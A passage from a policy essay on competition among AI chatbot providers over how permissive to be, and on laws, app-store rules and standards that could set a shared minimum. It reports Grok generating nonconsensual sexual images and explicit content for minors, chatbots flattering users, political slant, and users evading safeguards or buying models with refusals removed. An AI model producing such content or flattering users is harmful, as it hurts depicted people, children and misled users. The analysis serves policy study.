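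That may be true, but its testers used accounts for 13- to 17-year-olds, so the assessment is poor evidence about adults. The features are also separate from permissiveness, because a company can send reminders or use daily rewards to keep people talking whether or not it permits erotica. For adults, a provider that permits erotica is mostly meeting a lawful demand, and stricter companies lose nothing by leaving that demand to it. The serious worry is that children will use the same product.

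### Minors and people in crisis

In Common Sense Media's tests, Grok's website didn't check ages and its app accepted whatever age a user gave, so a teenager could use the adult companions. Strict rules at ChatGPT can't prevent this. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Friend or Tool?* (2025) warned that with different protections on every service, "teens inevitably find the weakest links". The centre gives no data on how teenagers move between services, but it cites a survey in which 72 percent of American teenagers had tried an AI companion and 52 percent used one regularly.

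Other teenagers get such material without looking for it. Over long conversations, Grok's red panda companion for under-18s began to answer in the voices of the adult characters and produce explicit content. A child in that position isn't seeking the most permissive provider, and would have been better off if the default safeguards had worked.

People in crisis are usually in this second position. Somebody who feels suicidal will probably confide in the chatbot they already use, which for most people is one of the most widely used. The parents of Adam Raine are suing over ChatGPT, which was not the most permissive chatbot available. Grok did badly in the tests too. It responded properly only to the most explicit statements about self-harm, and it sometimes discouraged users from seeking professional help. But the same kind of failure in ChatGPT would affect far more people.

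Answers to a person in crisis are also hard to rank from strict to permissive, since a flat refusal may do harm too. A provider can improve its answers by training its model to notice distress and respond well, largely regardless of what its rivals permit.

### Flattery and political slant

The weakest-link claim hardly applies to flattery and political bias, because a more flattering chatbot does not affect people who use a different one. Few people ask a chatbot to mislead them. They ask about a business idea or an election and get an answer that is too kind or leans to one side, often without noticing.

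The claim about competitive pressure is more plausible here because many users like flattery. An Oxford Internet Institute paper, cited by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, found that training models to be warmer made them less reliable. Yet complaints about the cooler GPT-5 forced OpenAI to partly restore the previous model within 24 hours. A company under this pressure may make its default model worse for everyone, including the many users who never complained.

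Political slant can arise without pressure from customers or any intention to deceive. Tang (2026), in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*, describes a study that American researchers published in *Nature* in May. When they asked ChatGPT in English whether China is a democracy, it replied that China is not generally considered one. When they asked in Chinese, it replied that the answer depends on how you define democracy. The researchers think that models pick up such differences from text that governments have already influenced. They found no evidence that any government had deliberately tried to influence the chatbots, though they expect governments to try.

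In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy about companies that secretly train models to distort factual answers for ideological reasons. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, calls that premise speculative and contrasts it with the refusals that the Oversight Board measured. The contrast is fair on the evidence, but a distorted answer can do more damage than a refusal, because a person who is refused at least knows that something is missing.

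Slant in a chatbot also affects people who never use it, because its users' votes affect everyone. A slight default slant in a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users matters more than an extreme slant in one that a few thousand people chose because they already agreed with it.

### When a permissive provider is a benefit

Tang reports that the Oversight Board measured refusals to criticise restrictive governments with people in mind such as a demonstrator in Brisbane who wants material for a protest about events in China or Saudi Arabia. The Board warned that such refusals end up "extending the long arm of restrictive governments across borders".

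That demonstrator benefits from the weakest link, because one willing company is enough. Helping harms no third party, and the model adds only convenience, since people wrote protest flyers for centuries without AI. The same is true of other lawful requests that cautious companies turn down, such as harmless questions from security professionals or explicit fiction for adults.

One willing provider is still a poor substitute for several. It helps only people who know about it. The people with the most reason to criticise a restrictive government often live under it, and they may be unable to reach the provider or may face prison for what its model writes for them. A provider can also change its rules overnight, as xAI and OpenAI have both done.

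A provider does not need to be permissive about everything to offer this benefit. The two models that wrote every critical flyer and limerick in the Board's test were also among the most likely to justify or satirise violence against the authorities, but a company could easily allow such criticism without allowing content of the violent kind.

### Whether rival sources correct one another

The legal scholar Jiawei Zhang takes the case for variety further in *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition*, arguing that competition can deal with much of the harmful content, bias and misinformation that chatbots produce.

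The argument is that chatbots compete both with one another and with search engines, newspapers and television. Trying a different chatbot is very easy, so a company whose answers get worse will lose users, and two or three strong rivals may be enough for this to happen. Readers can also check a doubtful answer elsewhere. On this view, a false or biased answer often does no real harm as long as readers are critical. Not every reader has to be critical, because companies will improve their answers to keep the careful users, which benefits the rest too.

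Zhang therefore prefers transparency rules and audits to bans and licences, and warns that strict rules on content would turn ChatGPT into an endlessly apologetic "SorryGPT". Zhang acknowledges that competition doesn't protect privacy or copyright well, and that governments might still ban some content, such as hate speech and deepfakes.

How serious the problem is here depends on how critical readers are. Zhang points out that during the Covid-19 pandemic, traffic to unreliable outlets rose sharply but most people still relied on trustworthy ones. Zhang also cites an experiment in which people were sceptical of news headlines written by AI. This is weaker evidence of critical reading than it seems, because the participants disbelieved more of the true headlines as well as more of the false ones. General distrust of AI may protect people from some errors, but it doesn't help them tell true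 claims from false ones.

Of the six cases, political slant on factual questions fits the argument best. If one chatbot gives an evasive answer about Chinese democracy, a newspaper or another chatbot can supply a plainer one. This works less well if all the models learned from the same slanted text. Criticism of governments fits too, more simply, because a second source supplies what the first one refused to give.

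The table puts flattery in the same case as slant, but it fits badly there because people who enjoy hearing that their business plan is brilliant have little reason to seek a second opinion. The argument also requires critical consumers, which children and people in crisis are not. Erotica usually contains nothing to correct, and a fake nude can humiliate its subject even when everyone knows it is fake.

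Competition among sources makes the weapons problem worse, because the danger lies in correct answers and a second source helps the user check whether an answer is correct. Zhang and colleagues let their novices use several models at once partly because someone planning an attack could compare answers in the same way.

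## Laws that bind every provider to the same minimum

Where a second willing provider adds to the harm, as with weapons, the obvious remedy is a law that bans the behaviour for every provider. All companies would then have to meet the same minimum level of restriction, and would differ only in what they restrict beyond it. A strict company would no longer lose users to lawful rivals by refusing what the law forbids, since those rivals would have to refuse it too.

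The four imaginary providers started with strictness levels of 9, 8, 6 and 3, and each would loosen to one step above its loosest rival. With no law, all four ended at 2 after a careless entrant arrived. If a law sets a floor of 6, the loosest provider must tighten from 3 to 6, the entrant can't start below 6, and the two strictest stop loosening at 7. The four then average 6.5, the same as at the start.

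Now suppose the entrant works from a country the law doesn't reach, and opens at 1. A determined user can go there, so the effective limit for that person is 1 whatever the law requires. The four lawful providers may want to follow the entrant down, but they can't go below 6. A law that misses one provider therefore does little about the weakest-link problem, but it still does a good deal to limit the effect of competitive pressure on the others.

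To answer both claims, a law has to cover the making of harmful material as well as its publication, because the AI provider's role is in making it. The law also has to apply to foreign providers, because users can reach their services. Regulators have to enforce it quickly, because a company that gains a million users in January may treat a fine two years later as part of the cost of gaining them.

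### What the laws on sexual images cover

Sexual images of real people are a good test of whether laws can hold every provider to the same minimum. Hardly anyone defends these images, the victims are not the people using the AI, and legislators can learn from the large number that Grok produced in January 2026.

The main federal law in the United States, the Take It Down Act, is about publication. Its ban on "knowingly publishing" real or synthetic intimate images of people without their consent took effect in May 2025, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image, and any identical copies they know of, within 48 hours of a valid request (FTC, 2026). A platform that fails to comply faces a penalty of $53,088 per violation, according to the law firm Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026).

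The Act leaves out much of what an AI provider does. It covers services with a forum for users' content, which fits the social network X much better than a private image app. *Take it down act notice removal social media deepfake* adds that some of Grok's images may not be explicit enough to count, that images made in private may escape the removal duty, and that it is unclear whether the owner of an AI tool could be criminally liable as the creator. The New York Times estimated that Grok posted 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. In the Act's first year, the Justice Department reported one conviction involving its criminal provision, of an Ohio man who had used AI deepfakes to harass people.

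The DEFIANCE Act would help victims more directly by letting them sue over sexual deepfakes. The Senate has passed it, but House leaders had not scheduled a vote as of late November, according to YAC News' *GOP Trump loyalists stall House bill on AI-generated rape media* (2026).

Minnesota went further than Congress and banned making the images. Its law forbids website operators, software developers and others to let users create a realistic image of an identifiable person that shows an intimate body part not visible in the original. The law took effect on 1 August 2026, with penalties of $500,000 per violation, but a federal appeals court put it on hold two months later at xAI's request.

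The EU now has the broadest ban. When the Grok scandal began, the AI Act already prohibited eight practices, but making fake nudes was not one of them. An amendment added it, and the European Parliament approved the change in June, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) announced. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. According to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, it covers systems that create or alter lifelike pictures or recordings to show the intimate parts of someone identifiable, or to show them in explicit sexual activity, unless they have explicitly agreed. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the law if either:

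- producing such material is what the system is for
- users can foreseeably and repeatedly get it without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent this

The part about missing safeguards matters most for competition on permissiveness, because a ban only on dedicated "nudify" apps would have missed Grok, a general chatbot that undressed people in images when asked. The EU ban also applies to companies outside Europe whose systems are used there (Faisal, 2026, *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*).

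The ban could still miss a good share of the images that researchers counted as sexualised, because many of Grok's pictures put women in bikinis or underwear, and these may show no "intimate parts". It would probably cover pictures of the transparent swimwear that some users asked for.

The fines are also weakest against small companies, where they may matter most. A large company risks up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so one with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €1.4 billion. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever figure is lower. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million would therefore owe at most €140,000. If half its income came from fake nudes, it could pay the maximum and keep most of that money. Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt's model predicts that small companies will supply the more permissive products,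 so regulators may need to take such products off the market instead of relying on fines.

Britain put more of the legal responsibility on the person who makes the request. Sharing an intimate image without consent, including a deepfake, has been a specific offence in England and Wales since January 2024. In 2025 Parliament made it a crime to create such an image or ask for one, but ministers brought that offence into force only in February 2026, after the scandal.

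The Online Safety Act also imposes duties on British platforms, with fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide revenue. Ofcom, the regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. But it said it could not investigate the separate Grok service for creating illegal images, because of the way the Act treats chatbots. Ofcom's powers could therefore cover a picture that Grok posted on X but not the same picture made privately in the Grok app. The government promised to close this gap.

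| Law | Making an image | Publishing an image | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act (US) | Not covered | A crime, and platforms must remove it on request | Largely ignores the AI provider |
| Minnesota's ban | Providers must not allow it | Not the law's subject | On hold since 2 October 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Providers must prevent it | Left to other laws | May miss revealing images short of nudity |
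| UK law | A crime for the person who makes or requests it | A crime, and platforms have duties | Unclear powers over separate chatbots |

### Eleven months from harm to lawsuit

Governments reacted to the images at very different speeds. The table shows the number of days since 31 December 2025, when Musk shared the picture of himself in a bikini and the surge in images began.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
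| 8 | X limits image creation on the network to paying users |
| 14 | California opens an investigation, and X promises further restrictions |
| 23 | A group of 35 state attorneys general demands that xAI stop |
| 139 | The FTC begins enforcing the 48-hour removal duty |
| 213 | Minnesota's ban takes effect |
| 275 | An appeals court puts Minnesota's ban on hold |
| 327 | Virginia and Oregon sue |
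| 335 | New Mexico sues |
| 336 | The EU ban takes effect |

The early steps were demands rather than penalties. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called Grok's role "shocking" when he announced his investigation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). He then sent xAI a letter that cited existing state laws and gave the company five days to confirm what it was doing, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*. The bipartisan group of 35 attorneys general also wanted xAI to remove the remaining images, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition* (2026).

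X made its main changes within two weeks, long before any of these states went to court. Embarrassment and the threat of legal action may both have contributed, but nobody outside the company can tell how much each mattered. Malaysia and Indonesia also moved quickly, announcing temporary bans on Grok. Blocking a service also prevents harmless uses, such as help with homework, but a government can do it in days.

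Virginia and Oregon did not sue until 23 November, the Associated Press reported in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). The defendants include X, its parent company SpaceX, and xAI, since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, claims that xAI removed standard safeguards to push a "lagging product" to tens of millions of new users.

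Jones's complaint alleges that xAI loosened its rules to win users, which is the first step in the competitive-pressure claim. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes the complaint as saying that the company saw "a market opportunity for more profits". But the states' complaints rely heavily on earlier news reports, so they add little independent evidence for now. If the cases proceed, the states may be able to demand internal documents, which could provide the direct statement of motive that the public record lacks.

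xAI replied that sexual content involving minors is "abhorrent", that it acted promptly when "bad actors" misused its tools, and that the people who attempt this should face prosecution. It has itself sued users whom it accuses of getting round Grok's restrictions. That would make sense if the users had defeated strong safeguards, but the states say that the safeguards were weak by design.

New Mexico's suit, filed on 1 December, also names Musk personally. MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk and xAI over Grok child abuse images* (2026) reports the state's claim that Grok made dozens of sexual images of adults and children from New Mexico, including real children. The state also alleges that employees, testers and users had repeatedly warned the defendants, according to Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026).

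All three states rely on consumer protection law, which makes these suits an indirect way to set a floor. Virginia argues that the companies misled people about their safeguards. A company that openly advertised a tool with no safeguards would be harder to sue on that ground, although a state might still call the product unfair. The penalties are also modest. Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation and New Mexico $5,000. If a court counted 10,000 violations in Virginia, the total would be $25 million, which SpaceX could easily afford. The states' demand that the companies give up their profits from the images may matter more.

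### Blocking only where the law requires it

In January, xAI promised to stop the Grok app from undressing real people, but only in places where such images are illegal. A company with that policy works out where each user is and applies the local rules, so the same model could refuse to alter a photograph in one place and agree to alter it in another. Users in Paris should have been refused since 2 December, and users in Minneapolis from 1 August until 2 October, when the court put the state's ban on hold.

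This policy shows that a legal minimum can influence even the most permissive large provider, which said it would refuse what the law forbids, at least where the law forbids it. But a legal minimum does little in places it doesn't cover. Siddiqui and colleagues found that people in the United States could still make the images in the app after the provider's promise.

The rules depend on where the user is, though, so the EU ban does little to protect a woman in Paris if a stranger in a country without a ban makes an image of her. It protects her better against people nearby, who are often the greater danger. In one of the private lawsuits against xAI, brought by three teenagers in Tennessee, the abusers had used one victim's school yearbook and homecoming photographs, which suggests that they had some connection with her school.

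Some users will get around a location-based block by using a VPN, as many Pornhub users did, or by downloading an unrestricted model. But many people made the images with Grok on impulse because the tool was in front of them, and a block that takes ten minutes to evade will stop many of those people.

### Duties on chatbots

Other laws govern how chatbots treat their users. California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, has applied since January 2026. It requires operators to have a procedure for responding when users express thoughts of suicide, including referring them to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors. People harmed by a violation can sue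 for at least $1,000 per violation.

The word "knows" is a weakness in the law because a company that never asks users' ages will know of few minors. Grok's website, for example, didn't check ages when Common Sense Media tested it. A provider that estimates ages takes on duties that a careless one avoids, so this part of the law could slightly reward carelessness. Requiring providers to make a reasonable effort to find out which users are minors would fix that.

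In August 2026 ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot on the EU's list of services that get the closest scrutiny under the Digital Services Act, a law on online content. The list is for services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. AFP's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026) explains that the European Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine to bring it under the law. OpenAI has four months to comply with duties to assess and reduce risks from illegal content and risks of harm to minors, users' mental well-being, elections and fundamental rights.

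These duties apply to the largest providers but not to small ones, however permissive. This makes sense for flattery or for conversations with people in crisis, where the largest providers matter most. But it does nothing about a companion app with a million users and no age checks, where a teenager refused elsewhere might go.

### Duties on frontier models

California's frontier-transparency law, SB 53, has also applied since January 2026. It covers catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone with a biological weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Companies that develop the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. They can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

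SB 53 sets a minimum for disclosure more than for conduct, because each company writes the framework it must follow. A company could include a clause like OpenAI's, which allows weaker safeguards when a rival is careless, and use it without breaking the law. A company that significantly changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which makes any loosening more visible. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of agreement among American states and other countries on requiring companies to publish and implement such frameworks.

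Congress is considering stronger measures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) compares three proposals, none of them law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, is the least demanding of these three proposals and has no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both would leave the testing to independent organisations. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three House members including one Republican, would put government evaluators inside the companies. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions by their models against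 other people.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a common minimum, because all companies would have to meet the same standards. The FRONTIER Act would still let the government stop a model it considered dangerous, but companies would know less in advance about what they must refuse. The MONITOR Act would require a check before anyone can use a model, which matters most for open-weight models because nobody can recall the copies after release.

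The SAFE AI Act's main problem is timing. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, which means July 2028 even if Congress passed it in January 2027. The International AI Safety Report put open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. If that gap is still roughly right, open models as capable as today's best closed ones will be available for download before the standards take effect.

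### Providers abroad and modified open models

The standard objection to a legal minimum is that the worst providers will ignore it. XVideos and XNXX ignored the American age-check laws and kept their users. A foreign image app with no European staff or bank account can ignore an EU fine, and a person who alters an open-weight model at home can ignore almost any regulator. The EU AI Act doesn't treat private individuals as "deployers" of a system, so its ban doesn't apply to someone who uses a downloaded model for personal purposes, although national criminal law may.

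The objection is correct about determined users. How much it matters depends on how many of the people who cause the harm are determined, and many who make fake nudes apparently aren't. A law that keeps undressing tools out of mainstream apps would prevent a lot of harm even if it had no effect on obscure websites.

Lawmakers can also reach some of the businesses between the original developer and the user. Abliteration, which sells a version of a Chinese model with most of its refusals removed, is based in Palo Alto and has to obey American law. The EU ban's wording covers such companies fairly well. The original developer might escape liability if users need "significant technical modification" to get the forbidden material, but a company that sells the modified version would have no such excuse. Courts will have to decide how much modification is significant, and their decision will matter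 a good deal to companies that publish weights.

The objection is much stronger for weapons, because the people most likely to do harm will search for a model that helps them. Many open-weight models answer most high-risk biology requests, and some come from Chinese companies that Congress can't stop from publishing weights in China. American law can still keep those people from using the most capable American models. That is useful while a few American companies make the best models, but it only delays access to that level of capability.

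### When a floor becomes a ceiling

A minimum can also hold standards down, for example when a national law forbids states to go further and the federal floor becomes the most that any state can require. The Great American AI Act, a federal draft from earlier in 2026, would have blocked for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety proposed up to then, but judged that this clause would make the draft as written do more harm than good. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, quoted by ArcaMax, objected that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

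The reply is that companies can't sensibly follow 50 different sets of rules. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that supporters of the FRONTIER Act made this argument in July, saying uniform national standards would avoid a patchwork. The argument is reasonable when applied to paperwork, because 50 different forms help nobody. It is weaker when applied to a ban on fake nudes, because a company can follow the strictest state's rule everywhere with little effect on its lawful business. By December, none of the three proposals overrode stronger state laws, so this problem has receded for now.

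A floor can also become a ceiling without any such clause, if companies treat the legal minimum as all that anyone can expect of them. In the example with a floor of 6, the two strictest providers still loosened, from 9 and 8 to 7, and their users lost some protection. Real companies often stay above the minimum when they see an advantage in it. Erotica for adults is legal, for example, yet Microsoft refuses to offer it and OpenAI shelved its plans. A floor doesn't remove a company's reasons for being stricter, but a company that wants to loosen its rules may defend the change by saying that it complies with all applicable laws.

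### Constitutional limits

American courts may not let legislators set some minimum standards. In its lawsuit against Minnesota, xAI argues that the state's ban restricts speech based on its content and covers a good deal of lawful speech as well as unlawful speech. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, xAI sued on 27 July, nearly three months after the ban became law and days before it took effect. District Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law on 4 September, mainly because the company had waited so long and had not shown irreparable harm. He didn't discuss whether the ban was constitutional.

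Frank wrote that the state plainly "has an interest in curbing the generation of those images" and that xAI did not dispute this (Klasfeld, 2026, *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban*). The US Justice Department had sided with xAI. On 2 October the appeals court put the law on hold, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Courts usually grant such orders only to challengers with a fair chance of winning, so this was a bad sign for Minnesota, but it was not a final ruling.

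In *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, Masnick (2026) criticises Minnesota's ban on nudification apps without sympathising with xAI. He says the apps deserve social shunning but calls the ban "ridiculously overbroad", and he warns that a badly drafted law lets Musk pose as a defender of free speech. If he is right, the problem is the drafting, and a narrower ban might survive. A state could copy several limits from the EU version, which exempts images made with consent, edits that don't expose anything more, and general-purpose providers that have reasonable safeguards.

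In 2002 the US Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on sexual images that appear to show children but were made without involving a real child. In 2025 it upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check visitors' ages. These decisions suggest that a ban is more likely to survive in court if it protects an identifiable victim, and that a rule keeping sexual material from children is more likely to survive than one keeping it from everybody.

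xAI's separate lawsuit against Colorado goes further into politics. Colorado's AI Act imposes a duty of care on developers, aimed at discrimination. In xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the company describes AI systems as instruments of "free expression". It claims that the law would make Grok promote the state's views, particularly on racial justice, according to Mealey's' *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State’s AI Act*. Whatever the merits of that claim, it is easier to defend a law against making a particular kind of image than one that affects how a model discusses a contested subject.

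### Floors against lawful criticism

The most serious objection to legal minimums is that governments will use them to protect themselves. Some, such as Thailand's, already enforce laws against criticising the authorities. xAI adopted the principle of blocking fake nudes where they are illegal. A provider that applies the same principle to all content will refuse to write a limerick about the Thai king for a user in Bangkok. In July 2025 a Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts after the chatbot insulted President Erdoğan.

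A badly set legal minimum is also worse than one company's mistake, because it binds every provider. If nine of ten providers wrongly refuse to criticise a leader, the tenth can still help, unless the law makes it refuse too. In the Oversight Board's tests, several models refused such requests even when the requests came from Australia, where the speech is legal, so one country's rules may already affect people who don't live under them.

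Democratic legislators can reduce the danger at home by naming specific harms. "An image of an identifiable person's intimate parts, without consent" leaves an official much less discretion than "content that threatens public security". The EU requires OpenAI to consider ChatGPT's risks to public security and elections, but also its harm to fundamental rights, which gives the company some basis for resisting an excessive demand.

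None of this restrains a government that wants to silence its critics, and such a government doesn't need a Western precedent to pass a censorship law. Providers can still decide which laws to obey. A company can refuse to generate fake nudes everywhere because they hurt people, and refuse to help suppress political speech even if it loses access to a country. But it then has to make its own moral judgements, which a policy of following local law was supposed to avoid.

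### Where a legal floor is feasible

A shared legal minimum is most likely to work for sexual images of real people and for child sexual abuse material. Legislators can define the images narrowly, an identifiable person suffers the harm, and regulators can test whether a model produces them. Modified models will remain available, but much of the harm comes from casual users of popular apps, which the law can regulate. The EU ban, which took effect on 2 December, is the best design so far, but as of 5 December nobody knew how regulators would enforce it.

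A minimum standard for minors is also feasible if the law requires every service that offers sexual or romantic role-play, including small ones, to check users' ages. Some checks will be wrong, and some teenagers will find a service abroad. A law can require a procedure for responding to people in crisis, but it can't easily specify what a good answer would be.

The case for a legal minimum is strongest for AI help with weapons of mass harm, but that minimum would also be the hardest to maintain. Almost everyone agrees that such help is wrong, and American law could bind the few companies with the most capable models. For models with downloadable weights, the law would have to apply before release, and other countries would need similar laws for the minimum to hold for long.

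Laws against flattery and political slant would require legislators to define what counts as too kind or too biased, and a government could easily abuse that power. Rules on disclosure and testing for the largest providers are safer. Erotica for adults needs no legal restrictions beyond those that protect children and real people's likenesses. Criticism of governments should have no required restrictions, because some users can get help only from a single permissive provider.

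## Shared minimums set by standards bodies, app stores and agreements among rivals

Providers can reach a common minimum without legislation. An independent organisation can publish a standard, a business that many providers depend on can impose conditions, or the providers can agree on one among themselves. All of these can be quicker than passing a law. But it is often less clear who is accountable for a bad private rule than for a bad law, because voters can remove the people who passed the law.

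### A published standard

In July 2026 FAR.AI released a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which lists the attacks that a frontier model should be able to withstand. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI built the standard entirely from defences that peer developers already run. A company therefore can't easily object that the standard is impossible to meet. Meeting it may be expensive, though, since the best-protected models FAR.AI tested took more than a year of steady investment.

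A minimum built from current practice can't require anything that no company has done yet. If current practice isn't good enough to stop models from helping with biological weapons, every company could meet the standard and the public would still be in danger. FAR.AI acknowledges that a model that meets the standard may not be secure, but says one that fails is open to attacks its peers already resist. It plans to raise the standard over time.

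Any company can ignore a voluntary standard. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that companies' safety practices fell below emerging standards, including the EU's code of practice, and still lacked basics such as independent oversight.

FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the models they buy to meet its standard. Suppose that meeting it would cost a provider $30 million a year, including business lost to extra refusals, and that its government contracts bring in $50 million a year in profit. The provider would comply, and if it gave all its customers the same safeguards, the public would be better protected too. A provider that makes only $10 million from governments would give up the contracts, and one with no government customers could ignore the rule. Procurement therefore works best on large companies and does little about a small, permissive provider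 that determined users can reach.

Governments don't always want stricter suppliers, as the US Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic showed. A government could, without contradiction, want looser terms for its own soldiers and stronger protection against people seeking biological weapons, but its buying power can push providers to be either stricter or looser.

Open-weight models can also escape a shared standard because some of the safeguards FAR.AI describes are filters and monitors that work alongside the model. A provider can run these on its own servers, but a person who downloads the weights can leave them out. A model could then meet the standard on its maker's website but not on a user's computer.

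A standard can also be wrong. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* points out that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models. A test of resistance to attack doesn't measure needless refusals, so a model that refused every question about biology could do very well on it. A government could also require a good score on a test that penalises needless refusals, such as *RefusalBench*.

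Nobody elected FAR.AI, and a researcher whose model became useless because of FAR.AI's standard would have no obvious way to appeal. If a government wrote the standard into its contracts, officials would have to defend the choice, which is an advantage of procurement over a purely voluntary scheme.

### Apple's rule for companion apps

Apple has more power than a standards body because it decides which apps its store carries. On 2 November 2026 it announced that apps with dating features, or with a virtual companion that offers sexual or romantic content, would get a minimum age rating of 18. Developers have until 12 January 2027 to declare whether their apps have such features, according to Apple's developer news page *Siri AI is now open to all developers*.

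The definition in Apple's *Age ratings values and definitions* covers any persistent character or conversational companion that engages in sexual or romantic exchanges, "whether scripted or generated". Tech Times UK's *Apple Cracks Down on AI Girlfriends and Boyfriends With Shock 18+ Rule* (2026) reports that the rating applies even if these exchanges are a small part of the app, so Grok's flirtatious companion Ani would seem to count. The article names Character.AI and Replika as apps the rule might affect, though Apple hasn't confirmed their ratings.

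If Apple applies the rule evenly, a companion app that keeps teenagers out will no longer lose them to a more permissive rival in the same store. But the rating depends on what developers tell Apple, and those with the most to hide have the strongest reason to lie.

The Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026) shows how badly self-reporting can fail. The group, which investigates large technology companies, set up two Apple accounts and two Google accounts for a fictional 13-year-old boy, and turned on parental controls for one of each. It then searched for terms such as "face swap" and "AI photo editor", and tested the first 15 apps from each search on AI-generated pictures of women who don't exist.

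The test accounts could reach 135 apps capable of making fake nudes or sexual videos, which Apple's and Google's app stores both ban. Each account could download dozens of them, with or without parental controls. Apps that the stores later removed still worked on the test phones.

Apple published tougher rules three days after the group asked it for comment. The rules now require apps to actively prevent nonconsensual intimate images, including those made with AI, and allow Apple to remove developers who add hidden features after review. Apple also told the press that it had removed 28 of the apps before it received the report, and that the testers had used older software without its latest protections, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple responds to U.S. senators over ‘nudify’ apps on the App Store* (2026). Even if both claims are correct, Apple had let those 28 apps into its store.

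The stores also make money from the apps they are supposed to police. The Tech Transparency Project put the total revenue of 135 such apps at $3.9 billion, which Sherman (2026), in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, misreads as Apple and Google's own revenue. At a commission of 30 percent, the stores' share would be about $1.2 billion. Much of that probably came from ordinary photo editing, since the apps had 5.5 billion downloads, but the commission still gives the stores a reason to be slow to remove a popular app.

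### What the stores did about Grok

In January 2026, three Democratic senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. According to Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, they argued that doing nothing would undermine the companies' claims, "in public and in court", that app stores are safer than direct downloads. The argument was well suited to Apple, which relies on safety to justify its control over what iPhone users install.

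Apple did act, but in private. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* describes a letter that Apple sent the senators on 30 January and NBC News later obtained. Apple had found that X and Grok both broke its rules and had demanded a plan to moderate their content. It rejected xAI's first update because the "changes didn't go far enough". In the next round, it accepted X's changes but rejected Grok's again and warned that it might remove Grok. It approved a later version of Grok as substantially improved.

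The Next Web says this explains the confusing series of restrictions that xAI announced that month. That is plausible, but xAI also faced lawsuits, investigations and bad publicity at the time, and the letter is Apple's own account to senators who had accused it of inaction. The rejected updates are the best evidence that Apple had some influence, since xAI had to change the app to get them approved.

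The resulting minimum was not very high. NBC News found that users could still get round some of the restrictions, and Sherman wrote on 3 December that both stores still carried Grok. No comparable action by Google has become public. Apple removes obscure apps by the dozen, but removing Grok would have angered millions of customers and a combative owner. The threat of removal is therefore least credible against the popular apps that most affect what casual users can get.

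Store rules also don't apply to websites. Apple can inspect an app before anyone installs it and stop distributing it later. A website runs in a browser, which Apple has already approved, and the site's owner can change what it offers without asking Apple. A teenager who can't install Grok can open its website instead. A model downloaded to a home computer doesn't need an app store.

Apple acknowledges part of this gap in its own rules. An app with graphic sexual content can't appear in the App Store, but its developer may offer it on a website or in another app marketplace. Apple says it will block an app from those marketplaces too if the app facilitates human trafficking or child exploitation.

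### Payment companies and Civitai

Payment companies can pressure websites that app stores can't control. Civitai is a site where people share AI models and generate images. The news site 404 Media had repeatedly shown that people used Civitai to make sexual images of others without consent. In 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai banned several kinds of content, including depictions of incest and self-harm. It also made content showing real people harder to find and stopped users from earning money from it, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*.

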